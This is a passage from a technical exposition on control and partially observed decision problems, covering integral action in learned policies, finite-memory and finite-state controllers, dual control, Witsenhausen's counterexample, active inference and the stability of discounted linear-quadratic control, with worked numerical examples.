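For other persistent disturbances, the controller has to remember different things. A disturbance that grows steadily has a level and a slope, so the controller needs two integrators in series. The daily cycle of outdoor temperature has a size and a phase, so tracking it also takes two numbers, but the pair must rotate once every 24 hours. An ordinary integrator cannot cancel this cycle completely, because a sine wave averages to zero.

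Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general result, which control engineers call the internal model principle, for linear systems in the 1970s. Suppose a linear equation generates the disturbances and setpoint changes, and these signals do not die away on their own. Suppose also that a controller drives the error to zero for all of them, and still does so after any small change in the plant. Then the controller must use feedback from the error, and its feedback loop must contain a copy of the equation. If the signals are constant, that copy is an integrator.

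The condition about small changes in the plant is essential. Suppose an extra sensor measured the heat loss through the door exactly. A policy without memory could then apply u = −0.5x − d, which brings the deviation to zero if the heater delivers what the policy commands. If the heater delivers only 90% of that, a tenth of the loss is not cancelled, and with d = −1 the room settles 0.22 degrees too cold. With the same weak heater, the PI controller still brings the deviation to zero, because its running sum keeps changing until the error is zero.

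A reward-maximising policy acquires an internal model only if the designer's POMDP calls for one. The LQG policy at the start of the section lacked an integrator because the transition probabilities contained nothing that persisted. (Whether an integrator deserves to be called a model of the world is a separate argument.)

### What learned policies leave out

Neural network policies trained on reward often settle close to the setpoint but not on it. In *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022) attribute this error to the network only approximating the best policy and to training stopping after a finite time. They also point out that the usual networks are stateless, unlike a PI controller. A carefully designed reward can trade speed against final accuracy, but in their view it cannot remove the error by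 itself.

Their remedy builds an integrator into the policy. They start from an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the return that will follow. They double the actor's outputs and keep a running sum of half of them. The controller adds this sum to the other half and sends the result to the plant. A penalty on both kinds of output helps the network learn to use them and fades out during training. A correction limits windup.

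Weber and colleagues tested this on two simulated electrical systems. In one, an inverter must hold a three-phase grid voltage steady while an unknown load changes. In the other, a controller must make the currents in an electric motor follow changing targets. For each system, they trained 550 agents with the integrator and 550 without it, then compared the best agent of each kind with a conventional PI controller. For the steady-state test, they held each load or target constant for 500 steps, ignored the first 100 or 200, and averaged the square root of the remaining error, scaled to the system's limits.

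| Steady-state error score | Standard agent | Agent with integrator | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid inverter | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Electric motor | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 52%, but the table's scores give reductions of 48% for the inverter and 62% for the motor. The 52% is the share of the inverter's error score that remained. Because the score averages the square roots of the errors, the errors themselves probably fell by more than these percentages.

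On the inverter, the agent with the integrator matched the PI controller in steady state and responded better when the load changed suddenly. On the motor, the PI controller was far more accurate in steady state. Weber and colleagues do not find this surprising, since nothing disturbed the motor and they had tuned the learning settings only for the inverter. The integrator also made training less reliable. On the motor, it improved the best agents, but the median agent was slightly worse with it than without it.

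The agents' inputs included their previous action and five past measurements, so it is not obvious that they needed an integrator at all. The PI controller for the heated room, with K = l = 0.5, can be rewritten as

u(t) = u(t−1) − x(t) + 0.75 x(t−1)

A policy that receives its last action and two readings can therefore perform integral action without any other memory. But this works only if the coefficient on u(t−1) is exactly 1. With a coefficient of 0.95, the open door leaves the room permanently 0.2 degrees too cold. A network that has learned approximately the right function will generally have an error of this kind, and correcting the last small part of it raises the reward very little. This fits Weber and colleagues' explanation, and it would apply even to the motor, which had no hidden disturbance, because the network's own error acts on the plant like a constant disturbance.

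The same reasoning suggests why their integrator left some error behind. A running sum stops changing when its input is zero. In a PI controller the input is the error itself, but in the learned controller it is an output of the network, which may be zero at a slightly wrong temperature. (Other designers instead feed the network summaries of its history modelled on the PID terms.)

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

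An engineer who knows that a disturbance is constant knows what the controller must store. For any POMDP, storing the belief state is sufficient, but finding the best action for every belief is usually impractical.

In a problem with two actions and two possible observations, a one-step plan is just an action, so there are 2 plans. A two-step plan consists of a first action and then an action for each observation, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. There are 128 three-step plans, 32,768 four-step plans and more than 2 billion five-step plans. Algorithms based on Smallwood and Sondik's work discard plans that are not the best for any belief, often nearly all of them, but there is no guarantee that few will remain.

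Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems in polynomial time, and finding one would show that P equals NP. For an infinite number of steps, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy achieves more than a given expected return. With discounting, an algorithm can still get as close to the best return as one likes, because it can ignore rewards that are far enough away, but this may take an enormous amount of computation.

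These are worst-case results, and many POMDPs, such as the LQG problem, are easy. But they do mean that a designer usually has to give up some performance to use a smaller memory, and needs to know how much performance is lost.

### Windows of recent readings

One simple memory keeps only the last N observations and actions. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly older information stops mattering.

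The window opens or shuts with probability 0.1 at each step, and the draught detector is right 80% of the time. Suppose one observer starts out certain that the window is open and another that it is shut, and the detector then reads "open" five times in a row. The first observer's belief that the window is open goes from 1 to 0.97 and then stays close to 0.96. The second observer's belief rises from 0 to 0.31, 0.68, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.96. After five readings, their starting beliefs make almost no difference, a property called filter stability. A policy can therefore use some standard belief for N steps ago and update it with the readings since then, and the result will be close to the true belief.

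Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, turn this into a bound on the cost. They choose a fixed starting belief and compute the belief that would follow from it for every possible window of readings and actions. These beliefs become the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, and its solution gives a policy that depends only on the window. Compared with the best policy that uses the whole history, the extra discounted cost is at most

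C · αᴺ · γᴺ

where γ is the discount factor, C is a constant that does not depend on N, and α measures how slowly the filter forgets. The factor γᴺ appears because the policy can use the complete history during the first N steps, so any loss begins only after that. If α is less than 1, each extra step of memory reduces the bound by a constant factor.

The number α comes from the transition and observation probabilities. For any two states, add up the overlap between their probabilities for the next state, taking the smaller of the two probabilities in each case. The lowest such total over all pairs of states and all actions is a number δ_T between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the present one at all. A similar number δ_O measures how much the observation probabilities overlap, and is 1 for a useless sensor. Then

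α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O)

For the window, δ_T is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and δ_O is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so α is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. The condition fails, even though the two observers agreed after five readings. If the window changed state with probability 0.3, α would be 0.64 and the condition would hold. The condition holds for any sensor if δ_T is above one half.

Kara and Yüksel stress that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Old readings can become unimportant because the plant changes so much that they go out of date, or because new readings are informative enough to replace them. The formula for α accounts only for the first, and a better sensor actually makes α larger.

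The bound also requires the discount factor γ to be below a threshold that depends on how sensitive the next belief is to the present one. With the paper's general estimate of that sensitivity, the threshold is never above 0.2, while most reward-maximising policies use discount factors much closer to 1. A variant of the theorem covers all discount factors, but only for plants that forget even faster.

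Later work removes much of this difficulty. Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces*, give a bound with no such limit on γ, and extend it to sensors whose readings can take any value within a bounded range. Their method sorts the readings into bins and keeps a window of N binned readings. If c is the largest possible cost per step, the extra cost is at most

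c/(1 − γ)² · (γ · s · w + 4αᴺ)

Here w is the width of the widest bin, and s measures how sharply the probability of a reading changes from one value to the next. One term comes from the bins and the other from the window.

This raises the question of whether finer bins or a longer window is better. Kara and colleagues answer it for the two extremes of sensor quality. When the sensor is very accurate, finer bins help but a longer window adds little, because the newest reading already locates the state. A longer window is better when the sensor is nearly useless, and finer bins then add nothing. Lengthening the window also takes much more computation than adding bins. With ten bins, three actions and a window of five, an eleventh bin multiplies the number of states by about 1.6, whereas one more step of memory multiplies it by 30.

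Even the improved bound is loose. For the window that changes with probability 0.3, with two heater settings and γ = 0.9, it requires a memory of 19 steps to guarantee a loss of less than 1% of the largest possible total cost. A memory that long has about 550 billion possible combinations of readings and actions. A much shorter memory would probably do well in practice, so the theorem is more useful for showing that the loss shrinks exponentially than for choosing the memory length N.

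Kara and colleagues also describe a second test for filter stability, which the original window passes. It requires that every reading be possible in every state, and that the plant can move between any two states in one step, with probabilities that are not too unequal. For that window, the gap between the two observers' beliefs, measured in log odds, shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, whatever the detector reads. They also prove that a program can learn a window policy from experience without knowing the model. The program uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, and treats each window as if it were a state.

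Windows do badly on the problem at the start of this section. If the heat loss drifts so slowly that the best l is 0.05, the last five prediction errors carry only 23% of the weight in the estimate. A running sum also keeps the contribution of the older errors, and it does so in a single number. If the hidden quantity never changes, δ_T is zero and no change in the plant makes old readings out of date.

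### Finite-state controllers

An integrator stores a real number. Its discrete counterpart, a finite-state controller, has a fixed set of memory states, often called nodes. Each node specifies an action, or a probability for each action, and each observation moves the controller to another node.

Many household thermostats work this way. One might turn the heater on when the temperature falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature crossed last. The thermostat has two nodes, "on" and "off", and this single bit of memory keeps the heater from switching constantly around the setpoint.

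A window policy is a finite-state controller whose nodes are the possible windows, but other controllers can use their nodes to store information that a short window would lose. For example, a robot might see a sign reading "left" or "right" at the entrance to a corridor, then pass 100 identical stretches of wall before it has to turn. By then, a window of the last 99 observations no longer contains the sign, but a controller with one node for each sign can store the direction in one bit, however long the corridor is.

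As Kara and Yüksel report, Huizhen Yu and Dimitri Bertsekas proved in 2008 that a policy with finite memory can get arbitrarily close to the best long-run average cost. Their result covers POMDPs with finitely many states, actions and observations, if the best average cost does not depend on where the run starts. They gave no bound on how much memory this takes.

The search is still hard when the controller has only a small number of nodes. Nikos Vlassis, Michael Littman and David Barber showed in 2012 that finding the best controller of a given size is NP-hard, even if each node can randomise its actions. Practical algorithms usually improve a controller step by step and may stop at one that is good but not the best.

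### No memory at all

The smallest finite-state controller has one node, so it responds only to the current observation, as a proportional controller does. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in 1994 that among such memoryless policies, a stochastic policy can outperform every deterministic one.

In a simple version of their example, a robot moves between two rooms that look the same. If it goes right from the left room, it reaches the other room and earns 1. If it tries to go right from the right room, it hits the wall, stays where it is and loses 1. Going left works the same way in reverse. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot starts in either room with equal probability.

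Since the rooms look the same, a deterministic policy without memory must always go right or always go left. A robot that always goes right crosses at most once, then hits the wall at every later step. Its return is 1 − 9 = −8 if it starts in the left room and −10 if it starts in the right room, for an average of −9. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each step is equally likely to cross or hit the wall, so its expected return is 0. In the long run, a robot that goes right with probability p has an average reward of −(2p − 1)² per step, which is highest when p = 1/2.

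| Policy | Starts in left room | Starts in right room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | −8 | −10 | −9 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with right | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The last policy needs one bit of memory, to record the direction of the robot's previous move, and never has to work out which room the robot is in. If the robot starts in the wrong room, it hits the wall once and crosses correctly at every step after that.

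As γ approaches 1, the gap between the coin-flipping policy and the best deterministic policy without memory grows without limit. Randomising gains nothing for a policy that sees the state or tracks the full belief, because for each belief a single action always attains the maximum in the equation for V(b). Randomness helps the robot only because it lets the robot act differently in two rooms that it cannot tell apart.

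Without memory, which policy is best may depend on where the run starts. A robot that goes right 53% of the time has an expected return of about 0.03 from the left room, slightly better than flipping a coin, but about −0.09 from the right room. In a fully observed problem, one policy is best from every state, and standard reinforcement learning methods rely on this when they improve the action in each state separately. When a policy depends only on the current observation, changing its action for one observation changes how likely each hidden state is given that observation, so an apparent improvement can make the policy worse.

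## When is it worth acting in order to learn?

Some actions make later readings more informative than others. Control engineers say that an action has a dual effect when it changes both the state and what the controller will later know about the state. The action that best holds the setpoint now may reveal little about the plant. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, described this trade-off between control and learning in a series of papers in 1960 and 1961 and named it dual control.

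In the LQG problem, the controller's actions don't affect how accurately it can estimate the state, so a Kalman filter can simply process whatever readings arrive. A single unknown constant multiplying the action is enough to make the accuracy of the estimates depend on the actions.

### A heater that may have crossed wires

Suppose the installer of the heating system may have crossed two wires, so that a command to heat cools the room instead. The room follows

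x′ = x + bu

where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The room starts 1 degree too warm, nothing disturbs it, and the thermometer is exact. The controller acts twice and after each action pays the square of the deviation. Effort is free.

A certainty-equivalent controller replaces b with its average, which is 0. In that model no action has any effect, so the controller does nothing and incurs a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The thermometer reads 1 degree too warm again, as it would with either wiring, so the controller learns nothing about b.

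If the first action is a small probe, ε, the deviation becomes 1 + ε or 1 − ε, which reveals b, and the second action brings the deviation to zero. The expected cost is 1 + ε², or 1.01 for a probe of 0.1. This problem has no best policy, because a smaller nonzero probe always has a slightly lower expected cost, but a probe of exactly zero has an expected cost of 2.

Sensor noise changes this. If the thermometer's noise has variance V, the two wirings produce readings centred on 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and a tiny probe leaves the two bell curves almost on top of each other. The probe has to be larger to separate them. Write m for the average of b under the belief after the reading y. The best second action makes the two actions add up to −m, which leaves an expected cost of 1 − m². The total expected cost is therefore

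1 + ε² + E[1 − m²], with m = tanh(ε(y − 1)/V)

Minimising this over ε gives the following results.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best probe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | As small as possible | Just above 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 1.96 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 2 |

The best probe grows as the noise increases, then shrinks to zero when the noise's standard deviation reaches 1. A probe of size ε adds ε² to the first cost and lowers the second by at most ε²/V, where V is the noise variance, so it can reduce the total cost only if V is below 1.

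That threshold depends on the weight of the second cost relative to the first. If a discount factor γ multiplies the second cost, probing is worthwhile only when the variance V is below γ. If the weight is 10, probing is worthwhile up to a variance of 10.

### Caution

Uncertainty about b can also make the best action smaller. Suppose the controller has one action left, and its belief about b has mean b̄ and variance s². The expected cost of action u is

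(x + b̄u)² + s²u²

The last term works like an extra penalty on effort, and the best action is u = −b̄x/(b̄² + s²). This is smaller in magnitude than the certainty-equivalent action, −x/b̄, and control engineers call the reduction caution. With b̄ = 1 and s² = 1, the cautious action is −x/2, with an expected cost of x²/2. The certainty-equivalent action is −x, with an expected cost of x², the same as doing nothing.

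Caution makes a controller's actions smaller, but probing requires larger ones. A controller that is cautious but never probes can get stuck, because its small actions reveal little about b, so its uncertainty remains and its actions stay small. With the crossed wires, b̄ is 0 and the cautious controller never acts.

A policy that maximises expected reward over beliefs needs no separate rule for when to act in order to learn. The equation for V(b) averages the value of the next belief over all possible readings, so an action's value already includes the benefit of any reading that will improve later decisions. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, measures this benefit as the optimal value minus the value a planner would compute assuming no further readings. With the crossed wires and an exact thermometer, the difference is 2 − 1 =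 1.

Planners that take shortcuts often leave out the value of the information an action provides. A planner that assumes it will get no further readings assigns no value to a probe, so it leaves the heater alone. Another common shortcut, QMDP, computes values as if the hidden state will become visible after the next step. A QMDP planner therefore assumes it will learn b without probing, so it also leaves the heater alone, and each planner incurs a loss of 2.

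### Signalling through the plant

In these examples, the same controller probes and uses the result. In Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample, a linear quadratic Gaussian problem whose best policy is not linear, one controller acts and another has to interpret the outcome.

The state x₀ starts out Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees it exactly and adds u₁. The second controller sees the result only through a noisy sensor and subtracts u₂:

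x₁ = x₀ + u₁
y = x₁ + v
x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The noise v has variance 1. Both controllers aim to minimise E[k²u₁² + x₂²], which penalises the first controller's effort but not the second's. The usual benchmark has k = 0.2 and σ = 5.

The second controller does not know x₀ or u₁. Zhu and Başar (2026) point out in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that if it did, the cost would be zero, because the first controller could do nothing and the second could subtract x₀. The same difficulty arises for a single controller that forgets its first reading and action before acting again.

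Linear policies do badly at the benchmark. If the first controller cancels the state completely, the cost is 1. If it does nothing and the second controller estimates the state from y, the cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615. Two linear policies tie for the lowest cost, 0.96. In one, the first controller removes about 4% of the initial deviation, and in the other it removes about 96%.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller pushes the state to +5 if it starts out positive and to −5 if it starts out negative. The state then serves as a signal to the second controller, which only has to tell +5 from −5. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never makes it confuse the two.

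| Policy at the benchmark | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| First controller cancels the state | 1 |
| First controller does nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear policy | 0.96 |
| Two values, +5 and −5 | 0.404 |
| Two values, best spacing | 0.365 |
| Best known policy | About 0.167 |

Later policies use more values, like the steps of a staircase. With more steps, the first controller usually pushes the state a shorter distance, but the second controller confuses neighbouring steps more often. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2016), in *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems*, searched for the best compromise. Their method starts with a first controller that chooses among candidate rules at random, then gradually reduces the randomness while tracking the lowest cost. It found a staircase with five steps on each side of zero and a cost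 of 0.16692. The steps slope slightly, which reduces the first controller's effort but leaves a small error that the second controller cannot remove.

The advantage over linear policies can be far larger. For k = 0.01 and σ = 500, *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) reports a cost close to 1 for the best linear policy and 0.00089 for an evenly spaced staircase policy.

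The example's practical importance is less clear. Grover and colleagues recount that John Doyle asked whether it was relevant at all, since linear policies are optimal and easy to find if the designer minimises a worst-case measure instead of the expected cost. They reply that designers usually know roughly how large the noise and the initial state will be. A design based on the worst-case measure does not use this knowledge, and it sacrifices performance to protect against events that will not happen, such as noise that always combines with the initial state in the most harmful way.

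A more direct remedy is to let the controllers communicate. A perfect link removes the problem, but linear policies can still perform poorly when the link is imperfect. Mehmetoglu and colleagues added a separate noisy channel to the benchmark. When the signal was nine times as powerful as the channel's noise, the best linear policy had a cost of 0.203, compared with 0.012 for their nonlinear policy.

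### What researchers know about the optimum

Nobody has found a formula for the best policy at the benchmark. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves that no formula in a broad class can describe it.

They first determine exactly when a linear policy is optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, meaning the initial state varies at most half as much as the sensor noise, a linear policy is optimal for every k. For larger σ, a linear policy is optimal only if effort is penalised heavily enough. The threshold for k rises towards 2 as σ grows, and at σ = 5 it is about 1.98, far above the benchmark's 0.2. The gain from signalling can become small well before k reaches the threshold. At k = 0.63, Mehmetoglu and colleagues' best policy had a cost of 0.844, compared with 0.961 for the best linear policy.

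Below the threshold, the ratio x₁/x₀ under an optimal policy keeps moving between two different limits as x₀ grows. No optimal policy can therefore be written using finitely many additions, multiplications, exponentials and logarithms, because the ratio would then eventually rise or fall steadily. This result applies only to exact formulas, and simple staircases can still come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost.

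The optimal cost is also unknown. Grover and colleagues calculated numerically that, for any k and σ, the better of a linear policy and an evenly spaced staircase has a cost at most eight times the optimum. One of their formulas gives a lower bound of about 0.028 at the benchmark, a sixth of the best known cost. The true optimum is probably much closer to 0.167, because recent searches have found only small improvements. The best cost fell from 0.190 to 0.1701 and then to 0.1673, but has since improved only in the fourth decimal place and beyond. These results don't prove that the optimum is near 0.167, because the search methods can miss a better policy of an unfamiliar shape.

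### Active inference

A reward-maximising policy values information only for the reward it will bring. Active inference, a theory of behaviour that Karl Friston and others developed in neuroscience, includes information in the objective itself. The designer specifies a probability distribution P̃(o) over observations, in which preferred observations have high probability. The agent then chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy, which in its most common form is the same as maximising

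E[log P̃(o)] + E[KL(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))]

The first term is high when the agent expects observations it prefers. The second term is the information the agent expects to gain. In it, Q(s | a) is the predicted belief about the state after action a, Q(s | o, a) is the belief after also receiving observation o, and KL measures how far apart the two beliefs are. If P̃(o) is proportional to exp(R(o)), the first term is the expected reward plus a constant, so the objective is reward plus an information bonus.

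*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) works out when such an agent maximises reward. The agent must know the transition probabilities and compute its beliefs exactly. Its preferences must also be proportional to exp(βR), with β growing without limit, so that only the states with the highest reward keep any weight. Under these conditions, an agent using standard active inference maximises reward when it plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further.

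The standard version falls short because it evaluates fixed sequences of actions and ignores how the agent could respond to later observations. With the crossed wires, the best fixed sequence is to do nothing, at a cost of 2. Sophisticated inference, a newer recursive version, assumes that each later action will be the best one given what the agent has seen by then. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The two theories agree as β grows because the information bonus that distinguishes active inference becomes negligible next to the reward and only breaks ties between equally rewarding actions.

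Wei studies the standard version without taking this limit, treating it as a planner that assumes no further readings but receives a bonus for information, which partly makes up for that assumption. Wei's bound on the loss from ignoring future readings grows with the square of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the reduction from the bonus grows only in proportion to the horizon. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, the bonus removes about 1% of that part of the bound. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

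The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information (a nat is like a bit, but defined with the natural logarithm). The crossed-wires example has only 0.69 nats of uncertainty in total, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The example does show how the information bonus can mislead an agent. With the reward −x², a small probe lowers the reward by ε² and yields about ε²/(2V) nats, where V is the noise variance. An active inference agent therefore probes only when the variance is below 1/2, while a reward maximiser probes at any variance below 1. Dividing every reward by 10 changes nothing for the reward maximiser, but the active inference agent then probes at any variance below 5. At a variance of 4, it probes even though the information is worth less than the reward it gives up. Wei argues more generally that the designer has to scale the rewards so that they outweigh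 the information bonus, or the agent may neglect its task.

Sophisticated inference has a different problem when β is finite. Its plans already allow for later observations, so they include the value of information for future reward, and the bonus then counts information a second time.

Da Costa and colleagues cite experiments in which people explore and keep their options open, and conclude that people do not purely maximise reward. Exploration alone is weak evidence for this, since an optimal reward maximiser also explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward. A stronger test would offer people information they could not use in any later decision. An active inference agent would give up some reward to get it, but a reward maximiser would not.

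## Does maximising discounted reward keep a system stable?

Maximising expected discounted reward does not always keep a system stable. Under an optimal policy, the plant can drift further from its setpoint at every step, even if the plant is linear, the model is exact and a stabilising controller exists. The discounted total cost can stay finite while the deviation grows, provided that discounting shrinks future costs faster than the growth raises them. The LQG policy avoids this problem because it minimises the long-run average cost, which would be infinite in an unstable loop.

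### What the discounted optimum guarantees

Take the linear plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with no noise and a fully observed state. The policy minimises

Σₜ γᵗ [ x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t) ]

Define a rescaled state z(t) = γ^(t/2) x(t) and a rescaled action v(t) = γ^(t/2) u(t). In these variables the discount disappears from the cost, which becomes the plain sum of zᵀQz + vᵀRv. It reappears in the dynamics:

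z(t+1) = √γ A z(t) + √γ B v(t)

The discounted problem is therefore an undiscounted problem for a different plant, one whose responses are all damped by √γ. Putting √γA and √γB into the Riccati equation for the control gain gives

P = Q + γAᵀPA − γ²AᵀPB (R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA
K = γ (R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA

Under the usual conditions, the policy u = −Kx stabilises the damped plant. For the real plant, this guarantees only that any long-run growth in deviations stays below a factor of 1/√γ per step. Deviations can therefore grow by almost 12% per step when γ = 0.8, and by 0.5% per step when γ = 0.99, which is enough to double them in about 140 steps.

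The same equation shows what goes wrong. It can be rearranged to say that the price of a deviation, xᵀPx, equals the cost of the present step plus γ times the price at the next state x′. Hence

x′ᵀPx′ = [ xᵀPx − (cost of this step) ] / γ

Without discounting, the total future penalty falls at every step. It is then a Lyapunov function, meaning a function of the state that is zero at the setpoint, positive everywhere else and always falling along the plant's path. Finding such a function is the standard way to prove stability. With discounting, the penalty remaining after each step is divided by γ, which raises it, so the total falls only if the step's penalty exceeds a fraction 1 − γ of the total before the step.

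A finite discounted cost does not prove that a system is stable. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that for policies that add Gaussian randomness to a linear rule, the discounted cost is finite exactly when the damped loop is stable.

### A plant that the optimal policy lets go

Let x′ = 1.1x + u, with a state weight of 1 and an effort weight of 1000. Without control, a deviation grows by 10% a step. With γ = 0.8, the Riccati equation reduces to 0.8P² + 31.2P − 1000 = 0, so P is about 20.9 and the feedback gain K is about 0.018. Under the optimal control u = −Kx, the deviation still grows by about 8% a step.

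| Discount factor | Optimal gain K | Change in the deviation per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.018 | +8.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.099 | +0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.149 | −4.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.186 | −8.6% |
| 1 | 0.195 | −9.5% |

Stability begins at γ = 100/111, or about 0.901.

The optimisation is correct. Starting from a deviation of 1 with γ = 0.8, the total discounted cost is 20.9 with the optimal gain, 31.3 with no control and 113 with the gain of 0.195. Every fixed gain that stabilises this plant has a cost above 55. A controller could also use the optimal gain for 100 steps and then switch to 0.195. The deviation would reach about 2,600 before the switch, but this would add just 0.13 to the optimal cost because discounting gives later costs so little weight.

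Whether this matters depends on what the discount factor represents. If each step really has a 20% chance of being the last, a run lasts five steps on average, and heavily penalised control effort to prevent slow growth would be wasted. If the designer chose 0.8 for convenience and the plant runs for months, the policy is useless because it lets that growth continue.

The heated room does not have this problem. With one state variable, the optimal policy multiplies the deviation by AR/(R + γP) at each step (taking B = 1), which is smaller in size than A. A room where deviations would persist unchanged without control (A = 1) is therefore stable under the optimal policy for any γ above zero. With two state variables, the optimal policy can destabilise a plant that is stable on its own.

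### Stability need not improve steadily

De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example:

x₁′ = −0.97x₁ + 2u
x₂′ = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u

The cost of a step is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². Without control, deviations die away. The optimal policy is stable for discount factors γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12.

This is probably because a positive push u lowers x₂ immediately but raises it later. The push also adds 2u to x₁, and one step later the plant adds 3.88 times that amount, 7.76u, to x₂. With γ = 0.05, the later increase gets only a twentieth of the weight of the immediate reduction, so the optimal policy makes the push and deviations grow by about 3% a step. With a much smaller γ, the pushes are too weak to overcome the plant's natural decay. As γ rises, the later increase counts for more, and the optimal response to x₂ shrinks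 and then changes sign.

A designer who knows A and B can check stability directly from A − BK. A program that has learned a value function might instead want to test stability from P, and de Brusse and colleagues compare several ways of doing so. An older test requires the price xᵀPx to fall at every step from every state. Their new one requires the matrix

γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q − (1 − γ)P

to be positive definite, meaning that it gives a positive number for every nonzero state. Their exact test adds a correction xᵀXx to the price and asks whether any X turns the sum into a Lyapunov function.

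| Test | Discount factors it certifies in the example |
|---|---|
| Older condition | 0.97 to 1 |
| New condition | 0.30 to 1 |
| Exact test | Below 0.02, and above 0.12 |

The older condition misses most of the stable range because a loop can be stable even if the discounted cost given by P sometimes rises. Its practical advantage is that it needs only K, P and the cost weights, while the new condition also needs B and the exact test needs the full model. De Brusse and colleagues leave open whether the new condition covers every case the older one certifies.

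### Raising the discount factor

The simplest remedy is a discount factor close enough to 1, which always works for linear plants under standard conditions. How close depends on the plant. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that also covers nonlinear plants. Suppose the optimal discounted cost from any state is at most C times the state cost of a single step there. The optimal policy is then stabilising if

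γ > 1 − 1/C

A policy that falls short of the optimum by at most δ times that one-step cost still stabilises the plant if C + δ < 1/(1 − γ). A plant that is hard to stabilise has a large C, so it needs a larger γ. The bound is conservative, since it requires γ above about 0.995 for the one-dimensional plant, although 0.901 is enough.

Noise prevents a system from settling exactly at its setpoint. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property for noisy nonlinear plants, called recurrence, where the state keeps returning to a region around the setpoint. It also uses the discount factor as the adjustable parameter.

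The drawback of a large discount factor is that it makes learning harder. Westenbroek and colleagues point out that learning can then require vast amounts of data and careful tuning, which is a serious obstacle on a physical robot.

Average reward, the objective in the LQG problem, has no discount, so a linear policy that lets a penalised deviation grow without limit cannot be optimal when a stabilising policy exists. But the average ignores any finite stretch of time, so a policy that performs terribly for a thousand steps and then settles down has the same average as one that performs well from the start. Learning is also hard to start, because every destabilising controller has the same infinitely bad score, so the score can't be used to find the one closest to working.

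Discounting can help with that last difficulty. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) describes discount annealing, which starts with a small γ and raises it to 1 in stages. In the one-dimensional example, doing nothing has a finite cost at γ = 0.8, so learning can start there and find the gain of 0.018. That gain has a finite cost up to γ = 0.854, so the next stage can use γ = 0.85, where the best gain is 0.050. This gain has a finite cost up to γ = 0.906, which allows a stage at γ = 0.9, where the best gain is 0.099. That gain has a finite cost up to γ = 0.998, so the learner can move to γ = 0.99, where it reaches a gain that stabilises the real plant. The final stage can then use no discount.

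Control engineers have also used the rescaling in the opposite direction, making later costs count more. Bijl and Schön (2017), in *Optimal controller/observer gains of discounted-cost LQG systems*, treat both cases in continuous time, with a weight of e^(2αt) on the cost at time t. A positive α guarantees that deviations decay faster than e^(−αt), which engineers call a prescribed degree of stability. But with constant noise, a positive α makes the total cost infinite.

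### Keeping the discount and changing the gain

For designers who have a reason to keep a small discount factor, De Brusse and colleagues look for a stabilising gain that loses little discounted reward. One of their methods minimises a guaranteed upper limit on the cost from a chosen starting state. Another looks for the stabilising gain closest to the optimal one. In their two-dimensional example, the closest-gain method raised the cost by less than 0.1% at every discount factor, while the cost-limit method raised it by up to 30%.

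The third method starts from a stabilising gain and repeatedly improves it, but shortens any change that would make the loop unstable. No step increases the cost. If the optimal gain would make the loop unstable, the process can approach it but never reach it.

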